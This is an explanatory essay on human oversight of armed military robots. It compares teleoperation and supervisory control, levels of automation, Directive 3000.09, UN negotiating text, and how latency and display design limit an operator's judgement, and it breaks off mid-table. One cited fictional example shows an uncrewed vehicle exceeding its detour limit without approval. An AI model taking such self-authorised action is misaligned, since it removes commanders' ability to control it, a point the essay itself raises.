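# Supervisory Control and Teleoperation of Military Robots: How Interface Design Affects Human Oversight

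## Two ways to control a military robot

People control military robots from a distance through teleoperation, supervisory control, or a mixture of the two. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot continuously, usually by watching its video. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and limits, monitors the robot as it acts by itself, and intervenes when needed. Armed forces use both methods on land, at sea and in the air, mostly for reconnaissance and sometimes to attack. According to *Telesystems* (Murphy, 2019), an overview of the field for robotics students, teleoperation was still the usual practice for mobile robots in the US Department of Defense and the emergency services.

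The control mode and the design of the interface both affect human oversight, which here means a person's actual ability to know what a robot is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. The interface includes the screens, maps, alerts and hand controls at the operator's station. An operator several kilometres away can monitor and control the robot only through this interface. They won't know about anything it doesn't show, and a stop button three menus deep may take too long to reach.

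### The two control loops

Engineers describe both modes as control loops, which are repeating cycles of measuring the state of the world, comparing it with the goal, and acting to reduce the difference. In teleoperation, a camera on the robot sends video over a radio link to a display. The person looks, decides, and moves a joystick. The command travels back over the link, the wheels turn, and the next frames show the result. This cycle repeats many times a minute and cannot run without the person. Murphy lists seven components of such a system. The operator has a display and a hand control, the robot has a sensor, a controller, an effector (wheels, an arm, a weapon) and a power supply, and a communication link connects the two sides. Murphy compares the operator's narrow camera view to looking through a keyhole.

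In supervisory control, a computer closes that inner loop by reading the sensors, working out the steering and turning the wheels, while a person works in a slower loop around it. In the standard definition, by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, one or more people intermittently program and continually receive information from a computer "that itself closes an autonomous control loop" through sensors and effectors. Lackey, Barber and Martinez (2014), in *Recommended Considerations for Human-Robot Interaction Communication Requirements*, reduce this to a contrast between a supervisor's occasional, discrete commands and a teleoperator's continuous ones.

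The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with office management. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report on a workshop of nine specialists, compare the operator with a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed action and condense the details into summaries. A manager who reads only summaries does not know everything the staff are doing, and Sheridan and Hennessy accept that the supervisor of a complex, partly independent system likewise cannot be aware of every event in it, or weigh every relevant fact even with full access to the data. They add that because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, he or she may be unable to tell whether it is correcting its actions against fresh sensor readings or just playing out a stored sequence of commands.

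Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five roles, which normally follow one another in this order:

1. Plan: decide what to hand over to the computer, and when to shut it down.
2. Instruct: program those decisions into it.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the loop to stop a task, start another, or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learn: take from the experience whatever would improve the next plan.

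The roles run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting alternate quickly, an intervention usually leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons take the longest to reach the next plan. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) point out in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, that how much a supervisor has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructing were. A good part of supervisory oversight therefore happens before the robot moves. A supervisor who draws a search area carelessly on the map may spend the next hour correcting the consequences, or may fail to notice them.

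The term "supervisory control" is used in different ways. Murphy applies it to everything from manual steering of an out-of-sight robot to full autonomy, and considers the finer distinctions not so important because control often shifts between styles during a mission. Real missions do work this way, but the narrower usage is better for judging oversight because it specifies whether the operator or the robot is closing the inner control loop at a given moment, which greatly affects what the operator knows.

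### Levels of automation

The example used from here on, including its figures, is invented. One operator controls four armed reconnaissance ground robots that watch a 2-kilometre stretch of road near a village. The robots stand about 500 metres apart, and each carries a day camera, a thermal camera and a machine gun. The operator sits in a vehicle 3 kilometres away with one large screen, a map and a joystick. Both farmers and fighters use the road. Robot 4 is closest to the village.

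The level of automation is the usual measure of how much of a given decision or action a machine performs, from none to all. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built it into a more general scheme. The table paraphrases Chen and colleagues' version.

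| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person as necessary |
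| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and takes no account of the person |

Some steps between levels matter more than others. At level 5 (approval control), the robot acts only if the operator approves. At level 6 (veto control), it acts unless the operator objects, so an operator's silence allows the action instead of preventing it.

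Parasuraman and colleagues separate four kinds of function that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A robot as a whole therefore has no single level. Suppose that Robot 4 drives itself along an agreed route and reports when it arrives, which is level 7. It also sweeps its cameras across the road by itself. This is roughly level 7 too, although the ten levels describe decisions and actions better than they describe looking. When a person appears, the software proposes one label, such as "unarmed", and the operator accepts or rejects it, which is level 4. The gun fires only after the operator approves, which is level 5. "Highly autonomous" and "under human control" are therefore each accurate for only some of Robot 4's functions.

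Real weapons have the same mixed profile. The Predator, an armed American drone, did not need continuous human input to fly and navigate, but Lackey and colleagues note that it relied on an operator to launch its missiles. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along its border with the North in 2010. Its sensors could automatically detect people at two miles in daylight and one mile at night, but its gun could not fire without a human command. An engineering journal reported that the SGR-1 also had an automatic mode in which it could decide to fire. If so, the level of automation for firing was a setting that somebody could change without changing the hardware.

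Some experimental evidence supports leaving the last step to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation, and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were larger under manual control than under either kind of automation, and participants responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. On these grounds, the study recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release. The result suggests that partial automation helps pilots stay attentive, but it is weaker evidence about their judgement, since a quick response can be wrong and the pilot still depends on the computer to identify the target.

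### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Public debate mostly uses three phrases instead of the ten levels. In the definitions that Human Rights Watch adopted, a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop needs no human input. The difference between in the loop and on the loop, like that between levels 5 and 6, is whether the weapon fires if the person does nothing.

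Beyond that, the labels are unreliable. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that a person's place depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it covers driving the car, including the steering and the decision to switch the system on, but is on the loop, watching, if it covers only speed and following distance. The US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" aircraft raise the same difficulty. A pilot in a crewed fighter would call plays for uncrewed aircraft to carry out. Some would place that pilot on the loop, but DiNapoli reports that a former NATO secretary general considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of it. The labels also do not line up with the two control modes. The operator of Robot 4 is a supervisor throughout, but she is in the loop for firing, on the loop for driving, and out of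 the loop for the image processing that determines which people she hears about.

DiNapoli also criticises the labels, as a separate failing, for setting no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. The Human Rights Watch report describes two air-defence weapons that illustrate this problem. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends the operator a recommended response, and the operator must decide at once whether to order the launch. The American C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, leaves the operator a veto, with half a second to use it, according to the military writer Peter Singer. By the definitions, the first operator is in the loop and the second is on it, but neither has time to find out much. Human Rights Watch in effect concedes the problem by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if the human on the loop supervises so little that the weapon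 is effectively out of human control.

Half a second is an extreme case, since the time is limited by how fast the shells arrive. An operator watching a road may have minutes. But the label would be the same whether the operator had half a second or ten minutes, and a sharp picture or a blank screen. Designers of control stations can change both the time and the picture.

### Situation awareness and calibrated trust

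Two concepts from psychology describe the operator's condition more closely. The first is situation awareness. Chen and colleagues recount that Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in 1995: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An operator can reach one level without reaching the next. She may see two people beside a stopped truck and not understand that they are repairing a drain, or understand this and still not foresee that they will walk towards Robot 4 when they finish. Any decision about force draws on all three levels, but a video feed directly supports only perception.

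The second is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what a machine can do in the circumstances. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. When trust exceeds the machine's capability, people tend towards misuse, which is inappropriate reliance. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, the result is disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

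One can write the ideal as a rule. Chen and colleagues give a version in which the operator should intervene only if

P(operator's decision is correct) > P(machine's decision is correct).

Suppose that at night, using a thermal image, the operator of Robot 4 correctly tells armed from unarmed people 70 per cent of the time, and the software does so 85 per cent of the time. Under this rule, she should accept the software's label. If at noon, when farmers are carrying long-handled tools, she is right 90 per cent of the time and the software 60 per cent, she should overrule it. But no operator can read either probability off the screen. Chen and colleagues observe that people often overestimate their own accuracy, yet many experiments have found that people rely too much on automation. Which tendency is stronger depends on the situation. The rule also treats all mistakes as equally serious,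 which is hard to accept when labelling a farmer as armed could get him killed.

An operator's beliefs about the machine govern her behaviour, whether or not they are true. Sheridan and Hennessy made this point in 1984, and noted that a supervisor who lacks trust spends extra time checking low-level functions. If she is supervising four robots, extra time spent checking one leaves less time for the other three.

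### One minute with four robots

Consider the same minute on the road under each mode. The times are illustrative.

Under teleoperation, the operator begins the minute steering Robot 2 out of a ditch towards a rise with a better view. Robots 1, 3 and 4 stand still, and their video runs in small windows at the edge of the screen. At second 20 a pickup truck stops in front of Robot 4, but the operator is watching the stones in front of Robot 2 and misses it. At second 35 Robot 2 reaches the rise, and she glances along the small windows and notices the truck. She parks Robot 2, switches the joystick and the main picture to Robot 4, and needs several seconds to work out which way its camera is pointing. From second 45 she pans by hand and finds two people beside a culvert, one of them holding something long and thin. She does not know whether they came in the truck or across the fields, and she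 is still looking when the minute ends. No gun has fired, because only she can fire one. For most of the minute, nobody has watched the road in front of Robots 1 and 3.

Under supervisory control, the operator plans before the minute begins. She gives each robot a sector to search, bars all four from entering the village, and sets the guns to fire only with her approval. This time Robot 2 climbs out of the ditch by itself while she reads a battery warning from Robot 1. At second 22, the software on Robot 4 detects the truck, turns the camera and sends an alert. At second 28, it labels the long object "possible weapon". She opens the alert at second 31 and replays the last ten seconds of video, in which two people climb out of the truck and lift the object and a bucket from the back. She thinks the object is a spade, so at second 45 she rejects the label and tells Robot 4 to keep its distance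 and continue watching.

She came to understand these two people sooner and better than she did in the first version. But a third person has walked out of the field near Robot 3. The software did not detect him, so she got no alert and has no reason to suspect that she missed anyone. As a teleoperator she would probably have missed him too, but she would have known that she had not been looking there.

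Small changes to the station would alter both versions. With a simple motion alarm on the side windows, the teleoperator might have found the truck at second 21. Without the replay, the supervisor would have had only a still picture and the words "possible weapon" to go on. A person's ability to oversee the robot therefore depends on both the control mode and the interface.

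## Stating which decisions a human must keep

Policies on military robots describe human oversight in phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control". These phrases are too vague to test a control station against, because almost any station satisfies some reading of them. To write a testable requirement, a designer has to specify a decision, who makes it, what the station must give that person, and what observation would count as failure.

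A human must decide whether a particular person is a target, whether to fire at that person now, whether to stop once firing has begun, and whether to change the settings under which the guns can fire at all. Most decisions on the road near the village do not need to be reserved for a human. For example, Robot 2 can choose by itself which side of a boulder to drive round.

### The interface clauses of Directive 3000.09

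The US Department of Defense sets rules for the interface itself in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 version. In general, these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". So that operators can make informed decisions about targets, the interface must be readily understandable to people trained on it, for instance by clearly indicating which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. Engagements must stay within the period and area that the commander and operator intended, and a weapon that cannot stay within these limits must break off the engagement or get further input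 from the operator.

None of these clauses contains a number. The table shows how a designer might supply numbers for the four robots. The requirements in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Clause in the directive (paraphrased) | Requirement that the station can meet or fail |
|---|---|
| Trained operators can readily understand the interface, including who does what | After seeing any screen for 5 seconds, at least 19 of 20 trained operators correctly state whether the gun can fire without a further command |
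| Transparent feedback on system status | Every screen shows each robot's gun state, mode and link quality. A change appears within 1 second, and the station marks any reading older than 3 seconds as old |
| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | From any screen, the operator can make all four guns safe with one action, and sees each robot confirm it within 2 seconds |
| Engagements stay within the intended time and area | An approval to fire lapses after 10 seconds, or as soon as the target leaves the sector marked on the map |

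Somebody has to justify each threshold. A requirement that 19 out of 20 trained operators correctly read whether a machine gun can fire allows one in twenty to misread it, and a commander could reasonably find that too many. The commander can object on those grounds only because the requirement contains a number. The directive also lists faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of weapon failure, along with malfunctions, jamming and coding errors, so developers have to guard against confusing screens much as they guard against jamming.

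The directive's definitions most clearly reserve target selection for a person. With approval control, the four robots count as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Their software may find, track and prioritise potential targets, and may time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. A specific target group is something like a particular formation of tanks, not a general class of targets. If the operator approved "anyone with a rifle on this road" and let Robot 4 select and engage individuals, Robot 4 would become an autonomous weapon.

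Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, but only if they have no mode meant to work autonomously. A new American weapon would therefore need senior review if it had a setting that let the gun fire by itself, like the one reported for South Korea's border sentry robot, even if nobody planned to use that setting often. Giving the operator a veto would not restore the exemption. The directive exempts weapons that apply lethal force under an operator's supervision only for certain kinds of defence against materiel targets, such as incoming rockets, so the exemption would not cover the guns on the road, which target people.

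The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how officials may approve them. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS news report, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's text does not support this as a general rule.

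The wording may also have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank analysis, dates the order to 5 June and notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and no reissued directive has come to light, though one may exist. A designer should therefore tie every requirement to a dated version of the policy. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This is close to human oversight, but the definition does not mention acting in time.

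Congress may add more specific duties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that tries to define what human judgment requires. The draft, which was not law, would require systems to allow supervision by operators, include ways to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also require them to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. "Adequate" is as vague as "appropriate", but anyone can check whether a station keeps records.

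### The UN text and the 2026 Review Conference

International wording is less settled. Since 2016 a group of governmental experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 collects the wording it has provisionally agreed on, but no part is final until the whole text is.

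The text's central statement is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It then lists measures that states "should" take. A human within a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations. Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting its target types, duration, area and number of autonomous engagements. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself. States should also provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training, and counter automation bias as far as possible.

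The limits on duration, area and number of engagements are the easiest of these to build into a station. An operator can draw an area on the map and enter an end time and a maximum number of engagements, and the robot's software can check all three before each shot. The requirement for "understandable interfaces" needs the same kind of work as the similar clause in the directive.

The text's measures appear not to apply to some weapons that a human controls only in form. They cover weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Setting the target's parameters in advance does not count as intervention, so the text covers a gun that fires at anyone matching a stored description. It appears not to cover Robot 4, whose gun waits for the operator's approval. On a plain reading, that would remain true even if the operator approved every request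 within a second, based on a blurred picture.

The text is not yet part of a treaty. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The legal news service Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate, since the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Delegates gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. For at least the next two years, designers who want firm requirements will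 have to take them from national policy or write their own.

### Control, judgment or command

Governments use different phrases for what the human must keep. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British defence policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to appropriate levels of judgment and care, while 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Although some of these differences are only in wording, others would lead to different control stations.

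The ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and many governments want binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument. Most governments at the conference held that the people who wrote the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Supporters can also point out that a government can easily loosen a voluntary rule. Directive 3000.09 is the policy of a single department, and the president ordered its revision in one paragraph of a memorandum. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

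The word "meaningful" also sets a standard of quality, which the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who are critics of the idea, summarise in *Meaningful Human Command* four elements that earlier reviews found in most definitions of it. First, the operator must have the training and the clear, reliable information needed to make informed decisions. Second, the operator must be able to intervene effectively, with enough time to understand the situation first. Third, developers must have designed and tested the system to be predictable and reliable. Fourth, a framework of accountability must cover the system's whole life. A control station would then have to meet the same minimum standard on every mission. If it gave the operator half a second to consider shooting a person, it would fail however urgent the mission was.

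Critics reply that "meaningful human control" is vague too, and Just Security considers it as ambiguous as the American wording. A ban would also be hard to police. An inspector can find a forbidden chemical in a shell, but *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) notes that meaningful control is a relation between people, technology and context, so inspecting the weapon alone cannot establish it. The paper adds that refusing to use a robot can also be immoral if soldiers must enter the line of fire in its place. It suggests restricting autonomy to particular settings. For example, Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales, fires automatically only against fast incoming missiles in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

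Examples like Goalkeeper also support the American position. Just Security reports that the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. A treaty that guaranteed every operator 30 seconds would make missile defence impossible, yet 30 seconds might still be too short to tell a farmer from a fighter at dusk. On this view, the developers of each system must work out what level its use requires, and the operator's station may need different modes for different tasks.

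A standard with no minimum can be lowered to match whatever the station already provides. If a programme office decides that five seconds is appropriate because the operator has five seconds, no outsider can show that it is wrong. Human Rights Watch asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, which would at least let outsiders see what level the reviewers had accepted. The United States is right that thresholds depend on the mission, but reviewers can still ask the same questions of any weapon, such as whether the operator had enough time, even if that means half a minute for one and ten minutes for another.

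Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing human control of military robots with human command. Continuous control depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. It also slows the robot to human speed, which removes much of the reason for automating. Hepworth and colleagues argue that armies already have a way to direct subordinates whom nobody can watch all the time. Under mission command, the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, leaves the method to the subordinate, and remains responsible for the result. They call the extension of this approach to machines "meaningful human command".

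They illustrate it with a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander has to send an unconscious soldier to hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within the limit. Then a fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the notification finally arrives.

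A station built for command would be designed mainly for giving orders, and the joystick would matter less. It would need a way to enter intent, limits and reporting triggers; a comparison of options; a read-back in which the robot restates its task; and a log. Much of this would also help the operator on the road, because with better instructions she has to intervene less later.

The fallen tree also shows why the model is hard to apply to guns. The vehicle went past its limit because it could not reach the commander, who approved the detour only after it had begun. A bullet, unlike a vehicle, cannot be called back. The story includes no decision to fire, so it does not show how a robot's initiative would work for one. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, a weapon that cannot stay within its time and area limits must stop or ask its operator. Hepworth and colleagues also describe meaningful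 human control inconsistently, first as micro-management that assumes little machine autonomy and elsewhere as supervision that need not amount to teleoperation. Their criticism is much stronger against micro-management.

The distinction between command and control narrows if orders given beforehand count as a kind of control. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, and distinguish it from real-time control, which a person exercises when the moral problem arises. Prior control leaves more time to think, while real-time control lets the person know more about the circumstances. The practical question is then which decisions someone can make in advance. A commander can decide in the morning that no robot may enter the village, but nobody can judge whether a man at the culvert is holding a spade until he is there.

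### What eight Dutch soldiers wanted

Soldiers who would work with such robots may not want to approve everything, even if policy would let them. Van Diggelen's team at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, explored this for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They imagined a dog-shaped robot with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, and with the abilities they expected robots to have in about eight years. It had no weapons because the ministry did not envisage arming it. In the scenario, an explosion has wrecked a block of flats in a fictional country. One team of three soldiers and five robots searches for victims, and another covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers.

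Eight soldiers walked through the scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality. It included robots working in and out of sight, a partly autonomous house search, help with sorting casualties, and a lost network connection. A week later, in a workshop, the soldiers named the values that mattered in such a mission and discussed how to rank them.

Several participants considered meaningful human control important but did not want the extra workload of approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, and some found it hard to tell whether a robot in view was friendly or hostile. The researchers responded with design requirements to limit communication and to show the robot's location and activity, and suggested making more decisions in advance. In the workshop, participants wanted robots to have an auxiliary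 role and people to remain responsible. They valued accuracy, reliability, transparency and training, and expected trust to grow slowly and be lost quickly. They also said that missions seldom go entirely to plan, which limits how much control people can exercise by deciding in advance.

These are useful leads for a designer, but weak evidence. Eight people took part, the study compared no alternative interfaces, and the published account gives no ratings or error counts. The most important limitation is that the study recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had. Van Diggelen and colleagues list this separately from whether a decision-maker had the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well, and an operator can feel in control of a robot that she has misunderstood. The soldiers were also on foot beside an unarmed robot. Even if they disliked approving its routine activities,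 they might still want to approve a shot.

### Four tests, applied to the decision to fire

A designer can break human oversight down into four tests of one named decision:

1. Information: the station gives the operator the facts on which the decision depends.
2. Understanding: the operator grasps what those facts mean and what will probably happen next.
3. Time: the operator can take in the facts, think and act before the decision stops mattering.
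4. Means: the operator's command has the intended effect on the robot, and the operator can see that it did.

The policies support all four tests, though unevenly. The directive's clauses on status feedback, understandable interfaces and deactivation correspond to information, understanding and means. Other texts address time more clearly, such as the UN text, which calls for timely deactivation. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person who receives a decision without enough time or awareness becomes a scapegoat for the designers, known as a moral crumple zone. The usual elements of meaningful human control also include the weapon's reliability and its users' accountability, but these are not among the tests because even an excellent station cannot provide them.

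Suppose that at dusk Robot 4 reports a man carrying a long object towards the village and requests approval to fire. The man is 120 metres from the first houses, and the operator's rules forbid firing once he is among them. The figures here and below are illustrative.

Her decision depends on what the object is, what the man is doing, who else is near or behind him, whether any friendly soldiers are in the area, and whether the picture is live. A station that shows a close-up labelled "weapon, 85 per cent" fails the information test because it covers only the first of these, and only as an estimate. A wider view, a replay and a map of the robot's line of fire would give her more information. The map could also mark areas that no camera has covered in the past minute, since the software sends no alerts about people it has not detected.

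A station could display all of this and still fail to make the operator understand it. To test her understanding, an evaluator could freeze the screen and ask her what lies behind the man, how certain the software's identification is, and where he will be in 20 seconds. If she thinks "85 per cent" means that the software has confirmed a weapon, the display has misled her, even if the figure is accurate.

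For the time test, suppose she takes 5 seconds to notice the request, 10 to work out where Robot 4's camera is pointing, 10 to watch the replay, 15 to check the surroundings and 3 to enter her decision, and the radio link adds 2. The total is 45 seconds. At 1.4 metres a second, the man will reach the houses in about 86 seconds, which leaves her 41 to spare. But if Robot 1 sends a similar request at the same moment and she deals with that one first, she will finish with Robot 4 after 90 seconds, 4 seconds too late, so the decision fails the test even though the screen is the same. Under approval control, the gun then does not fire, which is the right result if the man is a farmer. Under veto control with a 30-second limit, it would have fired before she finished checking, even if Robot 4's request had been the only one.

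The operator's controls have to work for stopping the gun as well as for starting it. Suppose she approves, the gun begins to fire, and a child runs out from behind a wall. If the picture reaches her 1 second late, she needs 1 second to react, and the stop command takes 1 second to arrive, a gun that fires 10 rounds a second will fire about 30 more before it stops. A bigger stop button would not help much, but the designer can limit each approval to a burst of three rounds, so that somebody has made part of the decision to stop before the shooting starts.

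Whoever makes a decision must pass all four tests by having the information, understanding, time and means to make it. An operator with a perfect picture but no working stop command can only watch. When a decision fails a test, the designer can improve the station, reduce the number of robots, or move the decision to someone who can make it earlier, and then test that person in the same way. For example, the half-second veto on the American C-RAM gives the operator too little time, but an officer may have hours to decide where and when to switch the system on. Similarly, a commander can decide calmly in the morning whether to use approval or veto on the road, so the station should not let an operator change that choice with one tap while three alerts are waiting.

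## Using teleoperation: what it demands and what oversight it gives

Teleoperation clearly helps oversight because the robot does nothing until a person commands it. A gun under direct control therefore cannot fire just because someone was too slow to object. However, steering the robot, aiming its camera and holding the trigger do not guarantee that the operator is exercising judgement. The link and the camera may give her too little information to judge by, and even with an adequate picture she may misread it or pass on a distorted account of it.

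Teleoperation matters even for robots that mostly drive themselves. In *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, the US Army researchers Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007) expected it to remain "an important default mode" for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. If Robot 2 cannot find its own way out of a ditch, the operator has to take over with the joystick.

### What the link and the camera take away

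Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and the operator seeing it, or between a command and its effect. Suppose that she drives Robot 2 at 20 km/h, which is 5.6 metres a second, over a link with 0.5 seconds of round-trip latency, half in each direction. A boulder comes into view. The picture reaches her after 0.25 seconds, when the robot has already moved 1.4 metres. She takes 1 second to react, which costs another 5.6 metres, and her command needs 0.25 seconds to arrive, which costs 1.4 more. The robot travels about 8 metres before it even begins to turn or brake. In general:

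distance travelled = speed × (round-trip latency + reaction time)

Halving the latency would shorten the distance by only 1.4 metres, because most of the delay is her own reaction time. Slowing to 5 km/h would cut it to about 2 metres.

Latency does more harm when an operator has to make a series of corrections. She turns the robot, sees no change for half a second, and turns it further. Then both commands take effect and the robot swings too far. The same delay makes it hard to aim a camera. If the camera pans at 30 degrees a second and she sends the stop command when a truck appears in the centre of her screen, it stops 15 degrees past the truck. If her zoomed-in view is 6 degrees wide, the truck is no longer on her screen.

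A low frame rate adds to the problem. At 5 frames a second, a robot moving at 20 km/h covers 1.1 metres between pictures, and the operator loses the smooth visual motion that people use to judge speed. Frame rates fall because video needs a lot of bandwidth, the amount of data that a link can carry per second. Uncompressed colour video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second takes about 220 megabits a second. Early Predators had modems that sent 1 to 3 megabits a second, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a critical report by an advocacy group. Software therefore has to discard nearly all the data, and the designer decides whether to give up frames, pixels or fine detail. A moving robot needs frequent frames, while an operator trying to identify an object in front of a parked robot needs pixels, so a good station would send fewer frames with more pixels when the robot stops. The National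 Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a workshop summary, noted that ground robots need more detailed imagery than aircraft do, and that bandwidth limited how much detail they could send.

The operator also has to choose between seeing widely and seeing well. Take a camera 640 pixels wide on Robot 4 and a man 200 metres away. These figures are illustrative:

| Field of view | Width of scene at 200 metres | Width of the man | Width of a 4-centimetre spade handle |
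|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 231 metres | 1.5 pixels | About a tenth of a pixel |
| 6 degrees | 21 metres | 15 pixels | 1.2 pixels |

The operator can hardly find the man in the wide view. When she switches to the narrow view, she can see that he is holding something, but its handle is about one pixel wide, and a rifle barrel would be no wider. She can also no longer see who is standing 15 metres to his left. Heather Linebaugh, a former US Air Force imagery analyst quoted by CorpWatch, said in 2013 that the picture was so coarse that a supposed weapon might be a shovel.

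Many ground robots carry their cameras low, which makes the ground ahead look compressed. From a height of 2 metres, the strip of flat ground between 10 and 11 metres away takes up about 1 degree of the view. From half a metre, it takes up a quarter of that, and knee-high grass can hide it. A ditch may appear as a thin dark line, or not at all. A single camera also can't reproduce the difference between the two eyes' views that helps people judge nearby distances. An operator in a vehicle 3 kilometres away doesn't feel the robot tilt or hear its wheels slip.

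Operators spend much of their time making up for these losses. Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017), in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, cite studies of search and rescue in which operators spent up to 49 per cent of mission time building situation awareness.

A link can also fail in only one direction. A U.S. Air Force report on a Predator crash in 2016 found that the crew had lost usable data from the aircraft while their commands still reached it. The aircraft never began its emergency routine and kept responding to those commands. The crew's video and instruments were unreliable, and their inputs put the aircraft into an unrecoverable spin. Of the four tests in the previous section, the crew still met the one for means to act but no longer met the one for information. A station should therefore show the condition of each direction of the link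 separately.

### What better displays achieved

Most teleoperation stations show video in one window, a map in another and the robot's status in a third. The operator has to work out how the views match, for example that a doorway on the left of the video is the gap at the top of the map. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, combined the windows. Their station draws a three-dimensional scene from the robot's map or range sensors, places a model of the robot in it, and shows both from slightly above and behind the robot. The live video appears on a panel in this scene, in the direction the camera is pointing, so when the camera pans left, the panel moves left around the robot.

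They compared this display with separate windows in a series of experiments. Some of the main results were:

| Task and participants | Separate windows | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route with a simulated robot (32 people) | 249 seconds, 237 collisions | 212 seconds, 30 collisions |
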